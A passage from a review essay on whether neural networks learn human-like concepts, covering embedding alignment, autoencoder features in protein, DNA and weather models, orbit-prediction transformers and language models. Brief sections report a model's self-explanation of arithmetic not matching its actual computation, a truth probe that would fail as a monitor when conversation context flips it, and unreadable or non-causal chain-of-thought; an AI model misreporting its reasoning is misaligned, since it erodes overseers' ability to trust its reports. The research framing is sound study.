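The most impressive evidence for a shared structure comes from translating between models' embeddings, the lists of numbers they use to represent texts. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between the embeddings of two text models. They used a million texts for one model and a different million for the other, so the training data never included the same text in both forms. Training rewarded the translator for producing embeddings that another network couldn't distinguish from real ones, for recovering the original embedding after translating it into the other model's form and back, and for preserving the similarities between texts.

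Jha and colleagues then translated the embeddings of new texts and looked for the closest match among 8,192 real embeddings from the other model. The closest match was the right text 82–100% of the time when the two models were built on different underlying networks. Because the translator learned without matched examples, this can work only if the two sets of embeddings have a similar shape that it can find. The result is hard to explain as a quirk of a similarity score.

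However, this evidence is about text, where Koepke and colleagues also found strong agreement. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, the success rate for translation between different underlying networks fell to 1–60%. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions, succeeded only 0–72% of the time. Even this test used only texts, so it didn't compare a network trained purely on images with one trained purely on text.

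Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a reason why two networks may give an object the same neighbours but at different distances. Like Squires and Ravikumar, they treat a representation as a sum of directions with different strengths. They use one direction for each attribute of an object and add some noise. An object has the same attributes in every network, but each network has its own directions and strengths. Suppose one network gives more weight to colour and another to shape. A lemon and a lime share so many attributes that they may be neighbours in both, though the distance between them differs. They prove that objects with enough attributes in common are close together if the noise is small and the directions are nearly at right angles.

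This could also explain Koepke and colleagues' results. Among 15 million pictures, many share all the main attributes of a given car, so which are nearest depends on the strengths and the noise. As evidence, Bangachev and colleagues extracted features with sparse autoencoders and found that these often matched better between image and text models than the original representations did. They also found that language models and text embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones, which is expected if scarce data make representations noisier.

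On this account, the Platonic hypothesis would be wrong about distances but right that networks learn the same underlying attributes. This is the most promising version of the hypothesis for finding shared concepts. But sparse autoencoders can divide even one network into different sets of features, so better matches between features don't establish that the networks share one set of attributes.

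### From similar geometry to shared concepts

Researchers also disagree about what networks would converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings of different kinds of data share semantic structure, but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint in terms of the probabilities of events, and the 2026 paper objects that representations can't converge to a probability distribution because it isn't a representation. This seems too harsh, since Huh and colleagues' formula does specify which similarities a representation of those probabilities would have, although the formula holds only in their idealised world.

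*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a deeper problem, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal state might occur when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or either dogs or badly lit horses. Two networks that confuse the same horses with dogs would get a perfect similarity score under either interpretation. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, which similarity scores don't measure.

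Similarity scores can also miss concepts that networks share. Two networks might both have a clear feature for snow, but if thousands of other features determine most of the distances between pictures, a picture could still have mostly different neighbours in each network.

A high similarity score doesn't show why two networks group the same things together. If both place the same ten pictures near a picture of a lighthouse, they may share the concept of a coast, or they may both rely on a mixture of height, isolation, weather and the way people write captions about old buildings, which no language has a word for.

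## Do models trained on scientific data rediscover scientific concepts?

Networks trained on protein sequences, genomes or weather records learn mostly from measurements of nature, whereas photographs and captions reflect what people found worth recording. This makes these networks the closest parallel to AlphaZero outside games. If a network trained only on protein sequences has a feature for binding sites, it can't have learned the concept from human writing. Experts in these fields also have precise concepts to compare with what the networks learn.

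People still influence what these networks learn. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a DNA model whose developers gave extra weight to the regions around genes and left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The model's scores for mutations in human virus proteins then did not correlate with the measured effects. GraphCast, a weather model from DeepMind, learned from a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based simulation, so its data already contain some known physics. Human labels also matter, because researchers usually identify a network's concepts by comparing its features with human-annotated databases.

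### Proteins: how many features match known biology?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The protein language model ESM-2 learned by filling in hidden amino acids in natural sequences, without any information about shape or function. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of a small version of ESM-2. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark things like binding sites and domains (sections of a protein with their own structure or function). Each pair of feature and concept received the score

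F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A feature's precision for an annotation is the share of the amino acids activating it that have the annotation. Its recall is the share of annotated domains in which it activates at least once. Simon and Zou counted recall by domain because many features are narrower than the annotations. For example, one feature activates on two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall would be 0.011 if counted by amino acid, but is 1 when counted by domain because it activates in every such domain in the test set.

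A feature matched a concept if F1 exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. The table gives the highest counts for any layer:

| What they compared with Swiss-Prot | Matches | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 2,548 of 10,240 | 143 |
| Single activations | 46 of 320 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features of a network with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled network still produced hundreds of features for particular amino acids, which are visible in the input, but none for the biological concepts, so the trained network's features for those concepts must depend on what ESM-2 learned. The advantage over single activations is smaller in proportion than in raw counts, with 25% of features (2,548 of 10,240) matching a concept compared with 14% of single activations (46 of 320). The larger difference is in the number of concepts covered.

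Across all layers, fewer than 20% of the features had a Swiss-Prot label, but the rest may still be understandable to humans. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe 1,200 features from examples, then use the descriptions and database entries to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between the predicted and real activations was 0.72. One of these features responds to a helix built from repeats of six amino acids, a structure that biologists know but that isn't marked in Swiss-Prot.

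A description of a feature is weak evidence unless someone tests it in this way. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 described all 16,384 features of a larger protein model, but a language model might also describe a feature that has no meaning.

The share of features that match annotations can also be a misleading measure of what a network has learned. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that learned to fold proteins, using input from another protein model, ESM-C. Annotations matched 21.3% of the features in the ESM-C input, but only 13.6% of those inside RumiFold. Yet RumiFold had dedicated features for more binding-site concepts (32 of 141, compared with 17 in the input) and more active-site concepts (13 of 69, compared with 7). Many of the matched features in the input detected protein families, which raised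 the percentage without covering more kinds of site. After further training on protein functions, 13.7% of RumiFold's features matched annotations, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary.

To test whether ESM-2 uses its features, Simon and Zou chose a simple pattern from collagen, in which every third amino acid is glycine. When they amplified features for this pattern at one glycine, the network gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places later. Features that respond to glycine in general had no such effect at a distance. This is good evidence that the network uses the repeating pattern, but not that it uses binding sites or other complex concepts.

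It is also unclear how much these networks learn about why proteins have the shapes they do. The review *From conservation scores to language models* describes parts of protein models that pass information between amino acids. In some of these parts, up to 63% of the strongest links join amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. But a network can find such pairs without learning any physics, because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store these evolutionary patterns. A network may therefore identify the same contacts as a biologist without having learned the biologist's explanation for them.

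### Have unmatched features led to discoveries?

Some apparent errors in the features turned out to be gaps in Swiss-Prot. One feature marks a pattern called the Nudix box, which Swiss-Prot lists for all but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix pattern for the exception. Simon and Zou found a missing enzyme domain in a similar way. These findings are correct and useful, but biologists had already recorded them elsewhere.

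Confirming that a feature reveals new biology would require a laboratory test. Simon and Zou also used a feature to propose binding sites in bacterial enzymes that had none marked, but they say that validating these sites needs further work. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports a similar result for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features correspond to known causes of heat resistance, such as certain chemical bonds, while others point to amino acids that nobody had linked to it, which the paper calls candidates. None of these features has yet led to a confirmed discovery, but they could suggest which experiments to try.

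### Genomes: a virus detector that works in some bacteria

The larger version of Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on 9.3 trillion letters. Brixi and colleagues took stretches of DNA that contain a known structure and looked for autoencoder features that are unusually active there. They found features for genes, for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of human genes, and for common shapes in the proteins that the DNA encodes. This search can find features for known concepts, but it can't show what share of all features correspond to known biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) also reports features for sites where proteins that regulate genes attach to DNA, so a model doesn't need to be as large as Evo 2 to learn such concepts.

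The features for human genes also picked out the parts of genes in the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in the training data. This is a fairly easy test because mammoths, like people, are mammals. The feature for coding DNA is also active on the genes of bacteria, which is more impressive.

Another feature responds to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It is also active on spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as part of their immune system. When Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers, the feature stayed active. They infer that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and hasn't just memorised viral sequences. But a scrambled spacer contains no viral sequence, so the feature must be responding to the surrounding DNA. A biologist would also expect viral DNA in that position, but wouldn't call the scrambled sequence viral after reading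 it.

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same feature in *LAMBDA*, using 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature marked prophages clearly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. After filtering out some of the noise, they measured its accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. The feature scored 0.636, while a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. The best conventional tool scored 0.11 higher than the classifier.

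The classifier had scored much higher, 0.966, on an easier test with equal numbers of viral and bacterial DNA fragments. Whole genomes also contain other mobile DNA that resembles prophages, which probably caused many of the errors. Simple letter frequencies don't explain the performance on fragments. When Lindsey and colleagues shuffled the letters within each fragment, the scores of all the models they tested fell to between 0 and 0.13. Evo 2 therefore has a useful concept of viral DNA, but it doesn't cover exactly the same DNA as the biologists' concept.

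Results are less encouraging for models of gene activity in single cells. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews studies of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. The models' internal connections reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. Such models also did no better than simpler methods at predicting what happens when an experimenter changes a gene's activity.

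### Orbits: accurate predictions without Newton's law

Physics allows a stricter test because researchers can simulate data from a law they know exactly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an r² above 0.9999.

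Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, from the rule that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other problems:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. To test whether their network had made the same step, Vafa and colleagues trained it on new tasks with small amounts of data and examined how it generalised. They did this rather than probe its activations because a quantity can be decodable without being used. A network that represents orbits in terms of masses, positions and velocities should readily learn other quantities that depend on them. It should also treat two orbits alike when their masses, positions and velocities are similar.

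In 100 such tasks, the network did neither reliably. It often gave similar answers for very different physical states, and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the force itself. In our solar system, where it saw 1% of the true forces, its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was

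F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a control, they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities. The same procedure then recovered Newton's law every time, so neither the task nor the search program was to blame. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for different parts of the data.

They ran a similar test on networks trained on Othello moves. When these networks learned new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When reconstructing the board, one network often made mistakes that left the legal moves unchanged. This is consistent with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it, because a network may track the board well enough to predict moves but not use that representation when learning a new task.

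### A reply: Kepler's concept or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more basic fault in the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more related than any others, so the network had to learn which positions are close together. It learned this only roughly. Probes recovered the coordinates from the symbols' representations with an r² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud of points. Because the network couldn't represent distance accurately, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

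The researchers then trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many past positions a network could see, and probed for Newton's forces and for the dimensions of Kepler's ellipses:

| Positions the network can see | Force (r²) | Ellipse (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

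The reason is easiest to see from the standard approximation for motion over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt²

With only two positions, the network can't trace much of an ellipse, but it can predict the next position by calculating the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse made better predictions because it was less sensitive to noise.

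These results weaken the conclusion that transformers learn only arbitrary rules of thumb from orbits. Given a suitable design, both kinds of network represented quantities that physicists use. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws require only two. They also kept the sun's pull the same in every simulation, so the networks could not learn how force depends on the sun's mass. Their evidence comes from probes, which don't show whether the networks would meet Vafa and colleagues' requirement of applying the force to new problems.

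Posner and colleagues use the original orbit experiment to argue that interpretability research explains the model and not the world. If a network never learned the mechanism behind its data, no tool can extract that mechanism from it. That is true of any single network, but the reply suggests that researchers can sometimes change the design so that the network does learn the mechanism.

### Weather: a cyclone feature that changes the forecast

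GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the eighth of GraphCast's sixteen layers. One of the autoencoder's 4,096 features tracks tropical cyclones. It reached an F1 of 0.48 against a set of storms that people had marked on weather maps, while the best single activation reached 0.01. Cyclones cover only about one in 10,000 of the points on GraphCast's map, so 0.48 is far better than chance.

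MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the feature might only have detected rotating air, so they changed its strength by between 5% and 50% in either direction throughout ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida. The predicted hurricane became stronger when they strengthened the feature and weaker when they weakened it, but it kept roughly the same path and still died out over land. Wind and air pressure also changed together as the laws of physics require, except at the largest increase, which made the storm grow out of control. GraphCast therefore uses this feature, or something closely tied to it, to predict how strong a cyclone will be. The physical consistency may come from later layers correcting unrealistic changes.

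Other features are harder to interpret. Two of them follow the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic, although GraphCast receives no data on ice and doesn't predict it. The network may have learned to detect the ice from its effects on the air, but MacMillan and Ouellette showed only a correlation, and other things change with the polar seasons. Even an untrained GraphCast had features with daily and yearly rhythms. Some features in the trained network follow the grid of points on which GraphCast does its calculations, and these often have nothing to do with the weather.

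Jiapei Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the cyclone concept more closely in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*. They trained five autoencoders on the same layer and compared their features with records of 205 cyclones. Each autoencoder had a different leading cyclone feature, with a median F1 between 0.345 and 0.512. The match also depended on the storm's stage. For Hurricane Dorian, one feature was weak and incomplete early on but reached 0.846 at full strength.

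In the early layers, the leading features fit a cyclone's current position best. From the eighth layer on, they fit its position six hours later better. One would expect this if the network gradually turns a description of the weather into a forecast, although these comparisons don't test whether the network uses the features.

### Expert concept or shortcut?

The protein studies come closest to measuring how often a network that predicts well has experts' concepts, because they start from long lists of concepts. In its best layer, the small ESM-2 had matching features for 143 of 433 concepts, or 33%. Before it was trained on protein functions, RumiFold had matching features for 28% of domain and motif concepts, 23% of binding-site concepts and 19% of active-site concepts. The true shares could be higher, since an autoencoder can miss concepts that a network has, or lower, since a feature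 that marks a small part of a domain can count as a match. Researchers in the other fields tested only a few concepts, often ones they expected to find, so their results don't provide a rate.

The networks seem to do best with concepts that summarise a visible pattern. Cyclones are visible in wind and pressure data and genes in DNA sequences, much as a threat in chess is visible on the board. The evidence is weaker for concepts that explain the pattern, such as gravity or the control of one gene by another. Training on prediction rewards such a concept only if the network can't predict as well without it. In the orbit experiments, a network given many past positions did better by fitting ellipses.

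Experts use the concept of an ellipse, but it is also a shortcut. A network could predict orbits accurately, and a probe could find the ellipse in it, yet the network might still fail in a new situation. For example, a planet moving around two stars would not follow a simple ellipse, although Newton's law would still apply.

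## Which differences between games and open-ended tasks matter?

Simulated planets, like chess pieces, follow exact rules, and every prediction about them is right or wrong. An assistant that drafts contracts or negotiates with suppliers has open-ended tasks, which lack fixed rules, a complete view of the situation or an exact measure of success. McGrath and colleagues thought that human concepts found in AlphaZero would probably turn up elsewhere, but these differences could weaken that inference.

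A difference can weaken the inference from games to open-ended tasks by making a system less likely to learn human concepts. It can also offer another explanation for why a system has those concepts, which makes finding them weak evidence of convergence. Language models are the best case for examining both problems, because they do the widest range of open-ended work and researchers can study the internals of many of them.

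### No exact measure of winning

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Such games have a minimax strategy that guarantees the best result against the strongest possible opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that sound self-play methods converge to this strategy without human data. People who get better at chess approach the same strategy, so it's not very surprising if they and AlphaZero both keep track of threats and king safety.

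Cooperative tasks have no single best strategy to converge on. Drivers are equally safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, and a program that practises only with copies of itself could settle on either. In the paper's clearest example, programs that learned to cooperate by exchanging messages, without human data, would almost certainly not use English.

Bakhtin and colleagues worked on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres and need one another's support. In the version they used, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through moves. An earlier program, DORA, learned by self-play alone. It was superhuman in a two-player variant but did poorly in the full game unless the other players were copies of itself. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) also describes versions that started from human games. These versions did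 better against human-like opponents if self-play stopped early, because further training too easily moved them away from strategies that work with people.

Bakhtin and colleagues reduced this drift by changing what the program maximises:

adjusted reward = expected score − λ · D(π, τ)

Here *π* stands for the program's move probabilities, *τ* for those of a network that imitates people, and *D* for the distance between them. A large *λ* keeps the program close to human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the program had higher average scores than every other player with more than two games.

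The experiments show that the networks' strategies diverged, but nobody probed the networks to find out whether their concepts also diverged. DORA may have the concept of a supported attack but follow its own conventions about whom to support. In much open-ended work, however, conventions are part of the concepts. What counts as a promise or a polite refusal depends on what a group of people expects, and a system that learned without people would have little reason to develop the same expectations.

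Language models may show a trace of the same effect when they answer questions. Usama and Chang compared 14 models on problems that most of them solved and problems that most of them failed. In mathematics, the models' activations were more alike on the solved problems (CKA of 0.89 versus 0.76). In science and in questions about common misconceptions, they were more alike on the failed ones. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, whereas other questions allow several lines of reasoning. But Usama and Chang proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and CKA was also high for untrained models, so the evidence is only suggestive.

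### When the input is not the whole situation

A chess position, plus a few facts such as castling rights, contains everything that matters for the next move. The rules also stay the same, so a threat is the same kind of thing on move 10 as on move 40. A network that faces changing rules might learn broader concepts or many separate narrow ones.

Human concepts can form despite hidden information or new circumstances. Othello-GPT inferred the board from the moves alone, and probes for chess concepts kept much of their accuracy in Chess960. A more serious difficulty is that memory, tools and other people can change what a representation stands for during a task.

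Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, demonstrated this with Gemma 3, a Google language model. They fitted a probe that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then measured how well the separation held up during a conversation:

margin = Σ [score of the true answer − score of the false answer]

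where the sum runs over the questions. If the probe gives a true answer 2 and the false one −1, that question contributes 3. If the scores swap, it contributes −3.

After an "opposite day" message and a few reversed answers, the margin became negative. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed. The first probe might have detected the answer expected of the model, which is usually the true one, so Lampinen and colleagues refitted it with opposite-day examples included. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the model's experiences reversed. A science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect.

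Gemma may still be using a concept that people understand. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role implied by the conversation, in which case the direction could track what is true according to that role. Readers of novels also distinguish between what is true and what is true in the story. However, a monitor that used the direction to detect true statements would fail in the conversations where it was most needed. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. Context therefore makes human concepts harder to identify reliably, but it doesn't clearly make models less likely to use them.

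### Human text in place of self-play

AlphaZero could generate more training data by playing itself, because the rules determine the result of every game. Nobody can generate millions of legal disputes with correct outcomes in this way, so language models start from text that people wrote, which gives them a direct source of human concepts. If a probe finds a representation of sarcasm in a language model, the simplest explanation is that the model learned it from sarcastic writing and writing about sarcasm.

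One way to test for inheritance is to change the text and keep the network design. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of a small GPT-2 model, five each on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code. He then used their activations to predict the brain activity of people who were reading or listening to English. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured activity, averaged over all layers:

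| Brain recordings | Untrained | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Reading 1,000 sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Listening to stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Reading word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

In the first two rows, training on English gave a clear advantage over training on code, which added almost nothing to an untrained network. In the other two, English and code did not differ reliably. The English advantage doesn't seem to come from recognising familiar words. When Parra replaced every content word in the stories with an invented one but kept the patterns in which the words occur, the correspondence for reading passages was about the same (0.115, compared with 0.107 for the original stories). *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) had also found that the correspondence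 depends on training on human language.

Part of this result is unsurprising, since we would expect a network trained on C code to handle English sentences worse than one trained on English. Correspondence with brain activity is also an indirect measure of shared concepts. But the experiment counts against the idea that any rich, structured data would lead to the same representation. These models' similarity to people depends at least partly on learning from people's language.

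Because language models learn from human text, they are more likely to have human concepts, but finding those concepts in them is weaker evidence of convergence. This also limits what we can predict about a system that learns open-ended work with little human text.

### One feature for several languages

Inheritance from human text doesn't fully explain how language models organise what they learn. English, French and Chinese texts all contain the idea of opposites, but a model could store it separately for each language. For a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, the company's researchers asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in each language. Of 27 features in the parts of the computation they considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts.

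To test whether the model used these features, the researchers suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in the language of each prompt. This worked only at about four times the features' natural strength, so they probably don't account for the whole computation. Still, the English features probably wouldn't work in the Chinese prompt if the model kept its languages separate.

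The researchers also translated paragraphs on many topics and calculated

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either

If each version activates 60 features and 40 of them are the same, the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for languages with different alphabets.

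The sharing has limits. English remained the model's default output language because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports many interpretable features specific to one language, mostly in the middle and late layers. Writing systems also matter. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) cites earlier work in which models transferred what they had learned only imperfectly between Hindi and Urdu, which are closely related but use different scripts. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) emphasizes script in its title.

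These results are some evidence for the pressures that theories of convergence rely on. Nobody programmed the model to use one feature for "opposite" in three languages, but doing so saves capacity. However, the sharing happens within a single network, and the text in all three languages already contained the concept. The results help explain why a network would reuse a human concept, but they don't show that it would have learned the concept without human text.

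### A familiar sum by an unfamiliar method

A model can inherit a concept from people without inheriting their way of working it out. In the same article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two calculations run in parallel:

1. An approximate path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at a sum near 92.
2. An exact path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the sum ends in 5.

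Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The features active for this answer were the same as before, so the explanation didn't match the calculation.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is a reusable piece of arithmetic. It was also active when the model predicted the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

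Other language models use geometry to add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that they add with a version of the clock algorithm described earlier. In *a geometric calculator*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a model that performs several small additions on circles at once. When the model adds 6 and 8, a circle of five positions gives 4, and so does a circle of ten. Since 14 and 4 share a position on both circles, the model needs others as well. Goodfire also steered the model along the circles to test whether it uses them.

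People can follow all of these methods once they are explained, so the methods aren't evidence of concepts beyond human reach. But they show that a correct label for a concept may reveal very little about how the network computes it. Someone who found "sum" in the activations and assumed the network adds the way people learn to in school would predict the wrong errors. People can make the same mistake with a chess network, but it is easier to make with a language model, which can produce a plausible human explanation on request.

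### Does training on outcomes move models away from people?

After learning from text, many language models go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for outcomes such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. This makes their training more like AlphaZero's, and it might replace the concepts they learned from text with whatever works best.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for such a change directly. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from a language model before, during and after reinforcement learning, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. They then measured

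drift = average activation after training − average activation before

Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.060 at layer 27, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step.

These features explain much of the apparent improvement. Training raised the share of the model's answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. Amplifying the strengthened features in the original model raised it to 19.2%. The researchers also took 29 problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning. The original version of that model solved every one at least once when given 64 attempts at each.

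This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities easier to use. But the main model had only 1.5 billion weights, the training was short, and the task was mathematics. When Du and colleagues trained the model for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did more than change the format. They also trained the autoencoder on activations from the end of the question, before the model began its answer, so the autoencoder's dictionary could be missing a new concept that appears only during the reasoning.

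Human-like behaviour does decline after such training. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Models trained to reason were 0.14 standard deviations less accurate than the versions trained only on text, and models trained to follow instructions were 0.11 less accurate. Among instruction-following Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the text-only versions got better at predicting people's choices.

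These effects are small, and they concern behaviour. A model that avoids a common human error will predict people's behaviour less well, even if it represents the problem in the same terms as they do. The goal of further training also matters more than whether a model receives it. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model further trained on human choices from some of the same experiments. This training made it better at predicting people's behaviour, even in experiments it wasn't trained on.

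Training a network on a different goal from the start may change its internals more. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, trained small networks of the same design on an artificial language. One learned to predict the next word, and another learned from feedback whether sentences were grammatical. The correlation between their representations was only about 0.08. The predictive network also accounted for more of the brain activity that 102 adults shared while learning the language, even though the adults were learning from feedback. The networks had two layers and their training inputs differed somewhat, so the goal may not explain the whole difference. Still, the contrast with Du and colleagues' result makes sense if learning from text establishes most concepts and later rewards adjust how a model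 uses them. That would be less reassuring about systems trained mostly by reinforcement learning.

### Search and written reasoning

The probes did not cover the search that makes AlphaZero superhuman, so the evidence is incomplete even for chess. Systems without a search may have to do more of their computation in their activations, where unfamiliar concepts would be harder to notice.

Language models that reason at length have a partial substitute in the intermediate steps they write down. These steps are in ordinary words, which may favour human concepts, but a reward for the final answer gives a model no direct reason to keep the steps readable or to rely on them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that such rewards do not by themselves ensure either that a reader can check the reasoning or that the answer depends on it.

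The evidence that the reasoning becomes unreadable is mixed. According to *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were more legible. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment through a different company's servers and got an average illegibility score of 2.30 instead of 4.30. None of the new samples scored above 5, while 29.4% of the original samples scored above 7. So some of the strange text probably came from how a provider ran the model. Any text that remains unreadable might be noise or an odd shorthand for familiar ideas, so it isn't good evidence of machine-specific concepts.

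### Forks, binding sites and fairness

Open-ended tasks rarely come with ready-made definitions of concepts like those in Stockfish's code. This makes human concepts harder to test for, though not less likely to be learned. If a definition is vague, researchers might accept a poor match.

The problem is manageable if the concept refers to something people can check. Players who disagree about whether a knight attacks two pieces can look at the board, and biologists who disagree about a binding site can do an experiment. In such cases, everyone can have reason to accept that a network's concept is wrong.

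People can agree on every fact and still disagree about what is harmful or fair. Suppose two people start a business, and one does most of the work while the other provides most of the money. Some people think an equal split of the profit is fair, others want to reward the work, and others the investment. A probe trained on the judgements of people who favour an equal split could find a "fairness" direction that the other groups would reject. Because there is no single human concept to match, a model that has learned from all three groups may represent each view separately, or some average that nobody holds.

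Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tried to measure the difference between clear and contested concepts. They took 100 texts from each of two categories and calculated

separation = average distance between categories / average distance within them

A value of 1 means no separation.

| Categories | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
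| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues link the low separation for hate speech to people's disagreement about what counts as hate speech. However, both sets of tweets came from one collection about the 2020 US election, while the other comparisons were between texts on different subjects. The researchers also averaged the activations over all the words in each text, which could hide a distinction that depends on a single phrase. A fairer comparison would also divide the same tweets by something clear-cut, such as whether they mention a particular candidate. If that division also scored close to 1, disagreement among people wouldn't be the explanation.

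The case for treating contested concepts separately therefore rests more on the argument than on this experiment. A model may well have a human concept of fairness, since people have written so much about the subject, but we can't infer that it has the same concept as the person relying on it.

### Why open-ended work might favour human concepts

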